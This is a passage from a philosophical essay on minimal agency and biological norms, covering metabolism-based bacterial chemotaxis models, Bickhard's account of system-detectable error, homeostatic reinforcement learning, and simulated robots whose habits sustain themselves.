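*Behavioral Metabolution* (2012), by the same three researchers, extends the idea to cells whose metabolism changes. If a cell acquires a reaction that lets it use a new compound, it begins to linger near that compound without needing a new sensor. Lingering keeps the cell supplied with the compound, which helps the reaction continue. Behaviour can thus help preserve a change in metabolism, and the paper suggests that this may have mattered in the evolution of early life.

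These models show that metabolism could guide movement, but not that it does so in any real cell. Egbert and colleagues set the energies of the reactions by hand, partly to produce the behaviour they wanted to study, and also supplied the reactions that made the second food usable.

They also concede that the cell's chemistry doesn't have to be self-producing to generate most of this movement. This concession matters more for the philosophical argument. A simpler reaction that turned food into some product would be enough, provided that the product made the cell tumble. A particle that tumbled whenever it contained a lot of a by-product that did nothing to maintain it could follow much the same path as the cell, yet nothing would be at stake for it. So one can't tell from a path alone whether a norm is guiding it. The cell differs from the particle because the catalyst that controls its movement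 also keeps it in existence.

### When the metabolism is a poor guide

Responding to its own metabolism can still kill a cell. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared four strategies in a model with the same two variables as the 2014 model, A for the cell's catalysts and F for its food. This cell also bursts if A gets too high, so it can have too much food as well as too little. Each strategy raises or lowers F in response to something different. Egbert searched for the best settings for each strategy, then tested it from many starting combinations of A and F.

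A cell that responds only to food acts to keep its food level, F, at a fixed value, and the best value is about 1.12. But no single food level is right for every cell. By the 2014 equation, a cell with A = 2 grows when food is at 1.4. If it reduced its food to 1.12, it would start to shrink and eventually die. Egbert found cases like this, in which a cell's response to food killed it but a different response would have saved it.

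A cell that responds only to A raises its food level (F) when A is below a target and lowers F when A is above it. This saves some cells that the food-based strategy loses. But a cell that starts with little A keeps increasing its food until A reaches the target, and by then it may have too much food to slow down before it bursts. Overall, cells using the A-based strategy survived from fewer starting points than those responding only to food, so connecting behaviour to the metabolism does not by itself make a cell better at meeting its norms.

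Responding to whether A is rising or falling worked better than either. How fast A changes depends on both the catalysts and the food, so this cell is indirectly sensitive to both. But it resists every change in A, even growth that would make it safer. Some of these cells settled at a tipping point, where a small disturbance could have killed them.

The most successful cell responded mainly to the rate of change when A was low and mainly to food when A was high. It survived from the most starting points and usually settled well inside the viable region. Part of its advantage may come from having six adjustable settings when the others had two, but Egbert's explanation doesn't depend on the exact scores. What a cell ought to do depends on both its own condition and its surroundings, so a cell that responds to only one of these will sometimes get it wrong. The model leaves out another advantage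 of sensors, which is that they can detect traces of a chemical that are too faint to affect the metabolism but still show where there may be more.

### What real bacteria respond to

The standard view of bacterial chemotaxis comes from experiments on *E. coli* that Julius Adler published in 1969. Adler found that the bacteria are attracted to some chemicals they can't metabolise, but not to some others that they metabolise extensively. Some mutants no longer approach a chemical but still metabolise it normally. Chemicals with similar structures also compete with one another as attractants, as one would expect if the bacteria had receptors for particular molecular shapes. Adler concluded that metabolising a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for approaching it, and for decades most researchers concentrated on the pathway from receptors to flagella.

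On this evidence, *E. coli* follows at least some of its norms blindly. A bacterium that swims towards a chemical it can't use is responding to the chemical's shape, not to any benefit.

*Azospirillum brasilense* behaves in almost the opposite way. Egbert and colleagues summarise the evidence, which Gladys Alexandre and Igor Zhulin reviewed in 2001. If researchers replace an attractant with a similar chemical that the bacterium can't metabolise, the new chemical doesn't attract it. If they block the metabolism of one attractant, the bacterium stops approaching that one but still approaches the others. If another usable food is present, it stops approaching any of the attractants tested. The better a chemical is for growth, the more strongly it attracts. Biologists call this energy taxis because the movement depends on how much energy the cell is producing. The cell usually produces this energy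 through its electron transport system, the chain of reactions that turns food into usable energy.

The simulated cells reproduced several of these findings, but Egbert and colleagues designed the experiments with those findings in mind. The agreement shows that a very simple mechanism could produce such behaviour, but it is not independent evidence that *A. brasilense* uses that mechanism.

Vegge and co-authors reported in 2009 that energy taxis also guides *Campylobacter jejuni*, a common cause of food poisoning. The chemicals that attracted it support its growth, and substances that block respiration suppressed the attraction. Alexandre's 2010 review describes receptors that connect metabolism to movement, which would make this metabolism-dependent rather than metabolism-based chemotaxis.

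Later work has also complicated Adler's account of *E. coli*. Adler had found that glycerol, which the bacterium metabolises, doesn't attract it, but Zhulin and collaborators observed attraction at similar concentrations. *E. coli* swims towards oxygen only if it can use the oxygen chemically. Bacteria still show limited chemotaxis after geneticists have removed most of the usual signalling machinery.

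According to Egbert's 2013 survey, several species combine metabolism-independent and metabolism-dependent control. *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* has to metabolise certain sugars before they attract it. It has one cluster of receptors at the end of the cell and another inside, and at the time of the survey it was still unclear what the inner cluster detects. Some strains of *Pseudomonas* approach one group of chemicals independently of metabolism and another group only if they can metabolise them.

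Adler's result therefore holds for many attractants but not all, even in the species Adler studied. One bacterium can follow several norms, with its metabolism helping to guide it in only some cases.

### Why regulation needs a partly separate mechanism

Barandiaran and Moreno had earlier argued, seemingly to the contrary, that a system can regulate itself only if it has a subsystem partly decoupled from its metabolism. Such a subsystem can change state somewhat independently of the reactions that build the cell.

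Barandiaran and Moreno begin with self-maintaining systems that have no separate regulatory subsystem. A simple network of reactions can be stable because of how the reactions fit together. If one product runs low, for example, the reaction that makes it may speed up. No part of this network regulates another, since the reactions that correct the disturbance are the same ones that were disturbed. This kind of stability can cope with small changes, but more complex networks are more fragile. A cell in a varied environment also has to switch between different ways of maintaining itself. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that whatever detects and corrects a dangerous tendency must be distinct from the process that has the tendency.

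Barandiaran and Moreno's first example is how *E. coli* changes its diet. It normally lives on glucose. When glucose is scarce and lactose is plentiful, lactose switches on a set of inactive genes, and the cell starts making what it needs to digest it. Because the inactive genes are not part of the working metabolism, the cell can keep them in reserve until conditions change. Barandiaran and Moreno call this adaptive but don't count it as agency, since the changes are mainly inside the cell. They do count chemotaxis in *E. coli*, because the bacterium alters its relation to its surroundings and then responds to the new conditions.

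*Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside insects, is at the other extreme. It has lost most of its regulatory mechanisms because its host provides such steady conditions. It keeps itself alive, but Barandiaran and Moreno classify it as neither adaptive nor an agent.

Their argument explains why bacteria have signalling pathways, but it doesn't solve the problem of blindness. They say that an interaction is good or bad *for the system*, and not just for an observer, when the system detects it and compensates for it. But the bacterium for whose metabolism sugar has become poisonous would still detect a fall in sugar and compensate by turning back towards it. Its pathway would kill the cell while working normally. The more independent the pathway is, the more easily this could happen.

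According to one partial account of how norms guide behaviour, an adaptive agent regulates itself in two linked ways. It regulates its vital variables through its dealings with the environment, and it regulates those dealings according to their effects on the vital variables. A cell's response to Adler's attractants shows only the first kind of regulation. Energy taxis comes much closer to combining both, because a chemical that stops yielding energy also stops attracting the cell.

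So the mechanism must be only partly separate from the metabolism. It must vary independently enough to correct the metabolism, but the metabolism must be able to influence it. The detector may not need to be separate. In the 2010 model, the catalyst is the main product of the metabolism and also controls tumbling, so the cell has no separate detector. It does have separate flagella, and these seem to be enough for simple regulation. A strict reading of Barandiaran and Moreno would exclude this cell, which is a reason to prefer a looser reading. The success of Egbert's switching cell suggests that more sophisticated behaviour may need separate detectors.

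### Electrified beads and the autogen

In a November 2025 article published online in *Adaptive Behavior*, Barrett and co-authors propose that a norm guides a system's behaviour only when the system itself presently discriminates better from worse. Under this criterion, it isn't enough that selection favoured ancestors with useful sensors, because that discrimination happened in the past and in a population. A cell that discriminates more sugar from less also fails the criterion unless the difference registers as better or worse for the cell.

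They apply the criterion to two systems much simpler than a bacterium. One consists of metal beads in oil under a potential of 26,000 volts. The beads collect into branching chains, or "trees", which carry charge away to a grounded electrode. The trees sway and move towards places where more charge remains, as if they were foraging. A tree lasts only while charge flows through it, and its shape helps the charge to flow, so the case for saying it has norms is about as strong as it is for a candle flame.

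The trees do not meet the criterion, however lifelike they look. The electrical forces that hold a tree together also move it, so in Barandiaran and Moreno's terms it has no mechanism separate enough to correct anything. Those forces pull the beads towards charge whether or not the movement helps the tree to last. The simulated cell moves around more when its catalyst runs low, which gives it a chance to find food. The current in a tree, like the catalyst, depends on how well the system is doing and affects how it moves, but when a tree runs short of charge, the forces on it weaken just when movement would be most useful.

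The other system is the autogen, a hypothetical molecular system that Terrence Deacon devised to show how something could maintain itself without yet being alive. In an autogen, catalysts speed up one another's production, and the reactions also release molecules that assemble into a shell, much as proteins form the coat of a virus. The shell tends to form where the catalysts are most concentrated, so it encloses some of them. The shell keeps these catalysts from drifting apart and using up all their raw materials. If something breaks the shell where raw materials are available, the reactions start again and produce a new shell.

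The autogen repairs itself, which a tree of beads does only in the sense that loose beads may reattach. But while its shell is closed, the autogen is inert, and nothing inside it changes when outside conditions get better or worse. A knock opens it whether its surroundings are good or bad. It then re-forms if there are raw materials nearby; otherwise its contents drift away. Re-forming is better for the autogen, but the autogen does nothing to bring it about.

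### How proxies could close the gap

Deacon has described a small change that would make the autogen more selective. Its shell would weaken when molecules of raw material stick to it, so the autogen would tend to open where raw materials are plentiful and stay closed where they are scarce.

The molecules on the shell serve as a proxy, a variable that a system can respond to and that usually, but not always, tracks what is good for it. For example, a useless molecule with a similar shape might also stick to the shell and open it in the wrong place, leaving the autogen in the same position as *E. coli* approaching a chemical it can't metabolise.

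All systems, blind or not, rely on proxies for their norms. Norms are virtual, so every mechanism has to rely on something that is actually present in or around the system. Even A is a proxy in Egbert's simulations, as shown by the cell that raised its food until it burst. Energy taxis relies on a proxy too. A bacterium might stay where it can produce plenty of energy even if it lacks some other nutrient or is being damaged by a poison that doesn't affect its respiration.

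These cases differ in what connects the proxy to the system's good. For *E. coli*'s receptors, past selection made the connection, and it does not depend on the bacterium's present state. If a bacterium lost the ability to use a sugar, the sugar would still bind to the receptor. In energy taxis, the bacterium's own metabolism maintains the connection, so if an experimenter stops the bacterium from metabolising a chemical, it is no longer attracted to that chemical. Researchers can therefore test for integrated norm-following by changing what is good for the cell, without changing the chemicals around it, and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match.

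Deacon's modified shell still fails this test because it responds to raw materials outside whether or not the catalysts inside can still use them. To pass, an autogen would need a shell whose strength also depended on the condition of its contents. A tree of beads would need some part that responded to a falling current by changing how the tree moved. Neither change would require anything like a nervous system, but each would add a new mechanism. Even a proxy that depends on the metabolism doesn't enable a cell to detect when the proxy is wrong. Bickhard explains that further ability in terms of anticipation.

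Barrett and co-authors say that nobody has yet described a real-life case of guidance driven by metabolism. If they mean metabolism-based chemotaxis in the strict sense, with no receptors or signalling pathway, they are close to right. The best candidates are the *E. coli* that lack most of their signalling machinery, and their chemotaxis is limited. But their criterion, which is whether the system now discriminates better from worse, doesn't seem to require such a strict reading. A receptor could help the system do this if the receptor's activity depended on the state of the metabolism. *A. brasilense* stops approaching a chemical when it can no longer metabolise it, and respiratory inhibitors have a similar effect on *C. jejuni*. These are real cases in which metabolism helps to guide behaviour, and they had been in the literature for well over a decade.

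Barrett and co-authors could still reply that producing energy is only one part of staying alive, so these bacteria may be distinguishing more energy from less rather than better from worse. The experiments so far don't fully answer this. To learn more, Egbert suggests starving or overfeeding bacteria before putting them in the same gradient. In Egbert's simulations, cells that responded only to food headed for the same place whatever their condition. Among the cells that responded to changes in their metabolism, those with little A stopped at a food level that matched their low reserves. If real bacteria differed similarly, it would be good evidence that they were responding to their own condition and not just to the food.

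## How a system can detect its own success or failure

A system fails by its own norms when what happens violates them, but it registers the failure only if what happens also changes something inside it that affects what it does next. For example, a bacterium that steers by its energy supply can fail without registering it when a poison damages it but doesn't affect that supply.

A system's actual success or failure can combine with the success or failure it registers in four ways. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) discusses research on hunger and thirst that provides an example of each.

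| Did the outcome meet the animal's need? | Did the animal register success? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A thirsty animal pecks a key, drinks the water it delivers and pecks again |
| No | No | The key stops delivering water, and the animal gradually stops pecking it |
| No | Yes | A hungry animal keeps seeking saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no food value |
| Yes | No | A key sends water straight into a thirsty animal's stomach, and the animal never learns to peck it |

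The water examples come from experiments that McFarland reported in 1969. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for a drink. McFarland then disconnected the green key and made a yellow key deliver water, by mouth for one group and through a stomach tube for the other. Both groups stopped pecking the green key. The group that got water by mouth switched to the yellow key, but the stomach-tube group showed no interest in it, even though it delivered water that their bodies needed.

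Their bodies did register the water, however. When McFarland varied the proportions of water that groups received by mouth and by tube, the animals stopped pecking after the same total amount. Water from the tube satisfied thirst without teaching the animals which action had brought it, so an animal can register an outcome for one purpose and not for another.

### Why learning requires detectable error

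Suppose a frog snaps at a pebble as if it were a fly. A biologist who sees both the pebble and the frog's response can tell that the frog has made a mistake. But if the mistake made a difference only to the biologist, the frog would have no reason to stop snapping at pebbles.

Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, therefore argues that an account of error must explain how a system could detect its own errors. The argument has four steps:

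1. To learn from a mistake, a system must change because of the mistake.
2. It can do so only if the mistake makes a difference inside it.
3. A mismatch that only an observer can detect makes no such difference.
4. So an account on which only an observer can detect the mismatch cannot explain learning.

The argument concerns learning by individuals. A population of frogs could come to snap at fewer pebbles because the frogs that snapped at the most pebbles starved, without any frog detecting its own mistakes.

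Learning requires what Bickhard calls system-detectable error, meaning a failure that makes a difference inside the system that the system can use without an outside judge. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2009) requires only that a system be able to detect its errors "however fallibly and occasionally".

Bickhard argues that since animals do learn from their errors, detecting an error can't require comparing what the animal takes to be there with what is really there. A frog trying to find out whether it has mistaken a pebble for a fly can't make that comparison, because its only access to what is really there is through the senses it is trying to check. Sceptics, who assume the comparison is necessary, have long argued on these grounds that nobody can know whether their own beliefs are true.

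### How a frog could find out about a pebble

On Bickhard's alternative, the frog compares nothing with the outside world. It only has to reach, or fail to reach, a certain state of its own:

1. The frog's senses respond to a small dark shape. This sets up an indication that it can flick its tongue now, and that doing so will lead to a particular internal state, such as the one that normally follows eating.
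2. The frog selects one of the interactions currently indicated. If it has also seen the shadow of a hawk, it may jump into the water instead.
3. It flicks its tongue.
4. It either enters the indicated state or doesn't.
5. Either result can affect what it does next.

Bickhard compares an indication to a pointer in a computer program, which directs the program to a procedure without describing it. The frog can therefore have such indications without already representing flies, pebbles or meals. In Bickhard's view, the frog represents an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat, not a fly.

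A pebble of the right size sets up the same indication as a fly. The frog flicks its tongue and gets the pebble into its mouth, but the state that follows eating doesn't occur. The indication has failed, and this failure is a fact about the frog's own internal processes. If the failure weakens the connection between shapes of that kind and tongue-flicking, the frog has learned from its mistake without identifying the object as a pebble.

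Flicking the tongue leads to eating only if several conditions hold, for example that the object is edible and stays within reach. If the frog fails to eat, the failure shows only that at least one of them didn't hold. A frog that misses a real fly also fails to reach the indicated state. *Normativity* (Allen and Bickhard, 2011) therefore separates the success of an interaction, which the frog gets as feedback, from the truth of what the interaction presupposes about the environment.

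How much the frog can detect also depends on which state is indicated. If the state is having something in its mouth, the pebble produces it and the frog registers a success. If it is a rise in nutrients some hours later, the pebble doesn't produce it, but by then the frog has done many other things and can't easily connect the failure with that flick of the tongue. Bickhard's mechanism explains how a system can detect that it hasn't reached an indicated state, but reaching that state may not be good for the system, as when an animal drinks saccharin.

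### Errors that only history can reveal

Other philosophers have asked how a representation can be wrong. If a state in the frog represents whatever regularly causes it, and pebbles cause it as well as flies, then it seems to represent "fly or pebble" and is never mistaken. Ruth Millikan argues that evolutionary history determines what the state is supposed to represent. Fred Dretske, in a 1988 book, appealed instead to the individual's history of learning. On either theory, the past sets the standard, so a present cause such as a pebble can fail to meet it.

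Bickhard accepts that these theories make error possible but objects that the frog could never discover its error. A frog knows nothing about how its responses to flies evolved, so it can't compare that history with what is in front of it now.

Millikan can reasonably reply that saying what makes a state wrong is a different task from explaining how an animal finds out, just as saying what an infection is differs from explaining how a doctor detects one. A frog that snaps at a pebble usually gets no meal, and it can register the missing meal without knowing anything about its ancestors. Bickhard's objection therefore doesn't refute the historical account of error, but it does show that evolutionary history doesn't guide learning, since an exact duplicate of the frog with no ancestors would learn to avoid pebbles just as quickly.

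Dretske held that during learning, an internal state comes to control a movement *because* of what the state indicates about the environment. Bickhard objects that this can't be a causal "because", since the animal has no access to the correlation between the state and the environment. That doesn't seem to follow, because the correlation can affect learning through individual meals, even if nothing in the animal detects the correlation itself. If a certain shape usually means a fly, snapping at it will usually end in a meal, and each meal can strengthen the response. But this defence assumes that each meal registers as a success, so Dretske's theory still needs an account of how that happens.

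### Reward as a reduction in need

Keramati and Gutkin provide such an account in the form of an algorithm. They build on reinforcement learning, the theory of how a system can learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. As Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, the designer of such a model usually decides what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin calculate it from the condition of the animal's body:

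1. They describe the body by variables such as temperature and glucose level. Each variable has a set point, the value at which it should ideally stay.
2. They define the animal's drive, D, as a measure of how far the variables are from their set points.
3. When an outcome changes the animal's condition, the reward is the drive before the change minus the drive after it.
4. The animal compares this reward with the one it expected from its action, and uses the difference to update how much it values that action.

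If the variables have values h₁, h₂ and so on, and their set points are h₁*, h₂* and so on, then

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m determine how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. If there is one variable, and n is 2 and m is 1, drive is the square of the distance from the set point.

Suppose an animal's energy level has a set point of 100 and is now at 80. The animal eats three identical meals, each of which raises the level by 10.

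| Meal | Energy level | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 to 90 | 400 to 100 | +300 |
| Second | 90 to 100 | 100 to 0 | +100 |
| Third | 100 to 110 | 0 to 100 | −100 |

The meals are identical, but the third counts as a failure because the animal no longer needs it. If the animal had started at 60, its first meal would have scored 700. The same calculation makes the animal averse to risk. At 80, a certain meal of 10 scores 300, while an even chance of getting either 20 or nothing scores 200 on average.

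Needs can also compete. If n is 4 and m is 2, the rewards in the table stay the same for an animal with only one need. But if its water level is also 20 below its set point, the reward for the first meal is only about 153. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence for this kind of competition, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour. Competition also means that reward doesn't depend only on how well an outcome meets one need, since the meal provides just as much energy whether or not the animal is thirsty.

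The three rewards in the table add up to 300, which is exactly how much the drive fell from start to finish. An animal that simply maximised this total would have no reason to avoid straying far from its set point, provided that it eventually came back. Keramati and Gutkin therefore multiply each reward by a factor, γ, for every step of delay, where γ is less than 1. For any path that ends at the set point, they show that

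total discounted reward = initial drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The initial drive is fixed, so the path with the most reward is also the one with the least deviation from the set point. If γ is 0.9 and the animal at 80 eats two meals straight away, its total reward is 300 + 90 = 390. If it waits one step first, the total is 270 + 81 = 351. Without discounting, the total would be 400 in both cases.

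A graded signal also helps an agent learn before it makes a fatal mistake, which it could not learn from. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point, knew nothing about which states were good and moved one unit at a time. In a million trials, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. It tended to turn back by chance before it had gone far, and by then it had been punished for each step in the wrong direction. This works because the agent's drive rises gradually. An agent would get no such warning from a poison that caused no harm until it killed.

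### How the model compares with real animals

Keramati and Gutkin simulated several earlier animal experiments and did no new ones. In one of the earlier experiments, reported by Mansfield and Cunningham in 1980, rats got a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. On the first day, the rats' temperature fell significantly. Over eight days, the fall gradually disappeared because the rats learned to respond to the cue by warming themselves. On the ninth day, the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. After four sessions without ethanol, the warming response had weakened.

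The simulated agent could either start a warming response when the cue appeared or do nothing. It learned to warm itself because this kept its temperature closer to the set point over the next 24 hours. The real rats are also a good example of detectable error, because warming up was the right response only if ethanol followed the cue, and the rats changed their behaviour when it no longer did.

The model also reproduces McFarland's results, but only with an extra assumption. Animals can't wait until they have digested a drink to learn how much it helped, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that animals estimate its effect from its taste and feel in the mouth. The reward depends on this estimate rather than on the actual change in the body. In the simulation, the estimate is correct for water by mouth and zero for water by tube, so the animals' indifference to the tube follows almost directly from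 the assumption. The assumption is still plausible, since it fits other evidence that food injected into a vein isn't rewarding and that dopamine neurons respond immediately to unexpected food.

This assumption also explains false success. Suppose the animal with an energy level of 80 drinks a saccharin solution that tastes like a meal of 10. It registers a reward of 300, but its energy level stays at 80, so the next drink can produce the same reward again.

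The model also makes new predictions. Suppose an animal presses a lever for one gram of food at a time, and the experimenter suddenly cuts the portion to an eighth of a gram. Keramati and Gutkin predict a short burst of pressing, because the animal waits as long as usual before its first press and then finds that the food doesn't restore its energy. Older models, in which an animal acts only when it drops below its set point, predict a higher rate of pressing but no burst.

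In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues report that later researchers have observed competition between needs in animals and successfully modelled it within this framework. This supports the framework, but the original model already included competition between needs, so a successful new prediction would be stronger evidence. Gutkin is an author of both the review and the original model's paper. Other later results come from simulations, including one in which agents learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of regulating their internal states.

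The review also shows why a single negative reward doesn't always mean an animal has failed. During an infection, a fever moves body temperature away from its set point but helps the immune system recover. An animal that minimises its total deviation over time may therefore have to deviate more for a while.

### Who supplies the set point

In the meal example, the modeller stipulates the set point of 100. If the animal's body broke down at 95, the algorithm would work just as before, and the animal would register success while eating a fatal amount. The model therefore explains how a system could detect success by a given norm, but not how the system could establish that norm. Barandiaran and Egbert's cell does establish its own norm, but it follows the norm without detecting whether it succeeds.

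Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution adjusts the set points in real animals. They also consider a rival view, that the body has no set point, only opposing processes that settle into balance. They answer that one can always redescribe such a system as having a set point at the state where it settles. This may be mathematically correct, but it doesn't provide a norm. Barandiaran and Egbert's cell can settle into death as well as into a living state, so by the same reasoning a dying cell would be approaching a set point of zero and receiving a reward at every step. Something else has to make one of these states the right one, and self-maintenance is the obvious candidate.

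Some researchers who use the algorithm deny that its set points are arbitrary. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes them as fundamental to an agent's viability and functioning. That is true of an animal, but it is true of a simulated agent only if its body works worse away from the set point. The paper's notion of vulnerability partly meets this requirement, since a vulnerable agent becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens. But if the modeller added this decline as a separate rule, the norm still comes from outside the agent.

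### Whether the error signal needs checking

An error signal can itself be wrong, so a system may seem to need a second signal to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on forever.

Bickhard replies that this regress begins only if something in the system has to interpret the signal, and nothing has to in the mechanism described above. The frog's later behaviour depends on whether it enters the indicated state, much as a float valve closes when a tank is full without anything reading the water level. This stops a regress of interpreters, but it doesn't make the signal reliable, because the mechanism can still fail, as when a float valve sticks.

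To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus, T, to the reward for foods that are very rich in fat, sugar or salt. If T is 200 in the earlier example, the third meal earns +100 instead of −100, and the animal's energy level reaches 110 before another meal registers as a failure. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with squared distance, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T divided by twice the size of the meal. In this example, that raises the set point by 10. The bonus also has the same effect as the animal underestimating its energy level by 10. So one can't tell from the rewards alone whether the animal is correctly following a higher norm or misreading its own condition; one also has to know what level of energy its body can sustain.

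Learning doesn't require a signal that is guaranteed to be right, because one signal can correct another if they have different causes. Sweetness comes from contact with the tongue, while hunger depends on what happens after digestion. Keramati and Gutkin cite a 2012 study by Beeler and co-authors, which found that taste without nutrition does not keep food rewarding. So an animal can eventually learn that a sweet food isn't nourishing, even though hunger is also an imperfect signal.

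An animal may be built so that the effects of digestion change its response to tastes, so it doesn't need to judge whether hunger or taste is more trustworthy. This counts as hunger correcting taste, rather than the reverse, because hunger is usually closer to what keeps the animal alive. The chain of checks therefore ends in the processes that establish the norm, not in an infallible signal. Some errors will escape every check the animal has, and they may kill it.

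### Whether a minimal agent needs to detect anything

The other objection is that minimal agency doesn't require detection. Barandiaran and colleagues count their swimming bacterium as an agent without requiring it to compare results with expectations. In discussing social norms, they remark that an individual's success or failure has some effect on that individual. But something can affect a system without the system detecting it. Starvation, for example, affects every cell, whether or not the cell can respond.

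Bickhard doesn't really disagree about the bacterium. According to the 2009 article, a system that can switch between ways of maintaining itself is an agent "in at least a minimal sense". Allen and Bickhard say that environmental conditions simply trigger the bacterium's swimming or tumbling, which can be appropriate or inappropriate. They introduce success and failure as feedback only when they discuss the frog, which must select one of several options.

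The 2009 article, however, holds that even a triggered activity involves an anticipation, which is false for the organism itself if the anticipated outcome doesn't occur. That would require some internal preparation that a bad outcome could disrupt, and it isn't obvious what this would be in a bacterium that can only swim or tumble.

So the objection is right that minimal agency doesn't require error detection in Bickhard's full sense. That requirement would exclude Egbert and colleagues' simulated cell, which regulates its movement according to its own condition without forming expectations. But an agent must still have some sensitivity to its own condition, or the tremor that happens to warm a patient would again count as an action.

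An agent that can detect its errors can also change how it meets its norms. If pebbles became more common than flies around a pond, a frog that could detect that it was getting less food might stop snapping at pebbles within its lifetime. A bacterium whose receptors attract it to a useless chemical will keep approaching it, and only its descendants might do better.

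## Norms that do not serve survival: habits, skills and social rules

A pianist practising alone plays a wrong note, stops and repeats the bar. She has failed at something and noticed it, but the mistake did not endanger her. The same is true of much of what people do and some of what other animals do, such as when puppies chase each other with no prey in sight. If survival were the only source of norms, either the pianist would not be acting or her mistake would have to threaten her survival in some hidden way.

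Judging a skill by its indirect contribution to survival, for example by whether a pianist earns her living by playing, gives the wrong results. She can play badly and still be paid, and a climber can succeed on a route that puts her life at risk. To cover people and many animals, the normativity condition needs norms that don't depend on survival.

### Barrett's dilemma

Barrett's complaint that enactive norms are purely negative covers more than the problem of ranking safe states. Barrett traces the restriction to *The Embodied Mind* (1991), in which Varela, Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out the enactive approach. They rejected the idea that organisms are optimally adapted, and they tied norms to the conditions a system needs to stay viable. Weber and Varela later spoke of a "mother-value", which Barrett takes to be just the system's continued existence.

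Enactive theorists therefore face a dilemma. If norms only forbid what threatens a system, they can't explain creativity, enjoyment or play. If norms also recommend some better way of being, Barrett thinks they conflict with autonomy, presumably because self-maintenance doesn't define what counts as better, so the standard would have to come from outside the system.

Growth is a problem for similar reasons. On Di Paolo's account, a disturbed system restores itself and may end up organised differently. Barrett objects that, on this account, the system aims only at restoration, so any improvement is luck. Suppose a woman breaks her right hand, learns to write with her left and is glad afterwards that she can use both. The account would imply that she was trying only to write again, and that being able to use both hands was luck.

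Enactive theorists have several replies. Adaptivity lets norms come in degrees, but these degrees measure danger to the organism. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher proposed in 2010 that one organism can contain several self-maintaining individuals, or "selves", and extended the theory to cover play. Barrett welcomes the idea of several selves but replies that each would still aim only at its own persistence.

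That answer seems hasty. An activity, rather than a body, might be what persists, in which case a wrong note could matter without being dangerous. Whether this also explains growth is less clear and depends on how an activity could maintain itself.

### How a habit maintains itself

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, think that performing a habit strengthens whatever produces it, including connections in the brain, and that disuse weakens it. A habit therefore has its own condition for persisting, which is that someone performs it often enough. A path worn across a lawn is similar. Walking on it wears down the grass, which makes others more likely to walk the same way, but if people stop, the grass grows back.

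This is an older and richer idea of habit than the one behaviourist psychologists left behind, on which a habit is just the probability that a stimulus will produce a response. To show that it could work, Egbert and Barandiaran built a simulated robot controlled by what they call an iterant deformable sensorimotor medium. The medium plays the part of the grass:

1. At any moment, the readings of the robot's sensors and the settings of its motors define a point in a space with one dimension for each. A robot with two light sensors and two wheels has a four-dimensional space.
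2. As the robot moves, the medium records "nodes". Each node stores a point in this space, how the robot's state was changing there, and a weight that starts at zero.
3. When the robot comes near a recorded point again, the node pushes the motors to change as they did before. It also pulls the robot towards familiar states. Nodes that are closer or heavier have more influence.
4. Each node's weight falls steadily, but rises while the robot is near its point.

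The weight, w, changes at the rate

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

where d is 1 when the robot is exactly at the node's point and drops quickly towards 0 as it moves away. A node therefore keeps its weight only if d averages at least a tenth, for instance because the robot spends a tenth of its time exactly there. If the robot never comes back, a node that starts at zero has only about 15 per cent of its original influence after 1,000 units of time. Egbert and Barandiaran chose these rates, but they did not choose which patterns of movement would last.

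In their first experiment, a robot with one motor and one light sensor moved along a line. A separate program drove it back and forth on one side of a light for 20 units of time. The medium then took over, and the robot kept moving in nearly the same way. When they put it back at its starting position, it soon returned to the same rhythm at the same distance from the light.

The second robot had two wheels and two light sensors. Egbert and Barandiaran trained it for 100 units of time to approach a light directly, to approach it with a wiggle, or to avoid it. Every 50 units, they moved it to a random place. The robot kept up the learned behaviour for longer than the nodes could have stayed effective without reinforcement, so the behaviour must have been renewing them. In a third experiment, they skipped the training and filled the medium with 5,000 nodes generated by random walks. Repeated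 patterns formed that depended on the robot's body and surroundings.

A robot can also have more than one habit. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* describes a robot with visual sensors that performed several distinct patterns. One was driving in loops with squarish corners, which it did for roughly 450 time units and briefly resumed three times near the end of the run.

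### Whether a robot's habit is an agent

Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, applied the three conditions of minimal agency to a robot of this kind. The candidates for agency are certain self-maintaining structures within the simulation, not the robot itself, whose wheels would last just as well if they never turned. Egbert argues that these structures are individuals and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that benefit their own viability.

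The 2014 equations help to show how a habit can have individuality. The nodes in a habit steer the robot through the states where those nodes are located, and these visits preserve them, while nodes outside the loop fade. The habit's own activity thus marks it off, although it has no membrane or other spatial boundary. The habit also depends on the wheels and the light, without which the loop would not close.

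As for asymmetry, the habit changes how the robot interacts with its surroundings. By turning the wheels, it alters how much light reaches the sensors, and so what happens next. Egbert draws attention to how asymmetry interacts with normativity.

Normativity is the hardest criterion to establish. When someone moves the robot and it returns to its old pattern of behaviour, the return is good for the pattern. This benefit is not enough to show normativity, because a bacterium also benefits when its sensors keep it swimming towards sugar regardless of its own condition. Egbert compares the robot's adaptation with chemotaxis that is independent of metabolism and chemotaxis that is based on it. The corresponding question for a habit is whether the habit's own condition helps to guide the robot.

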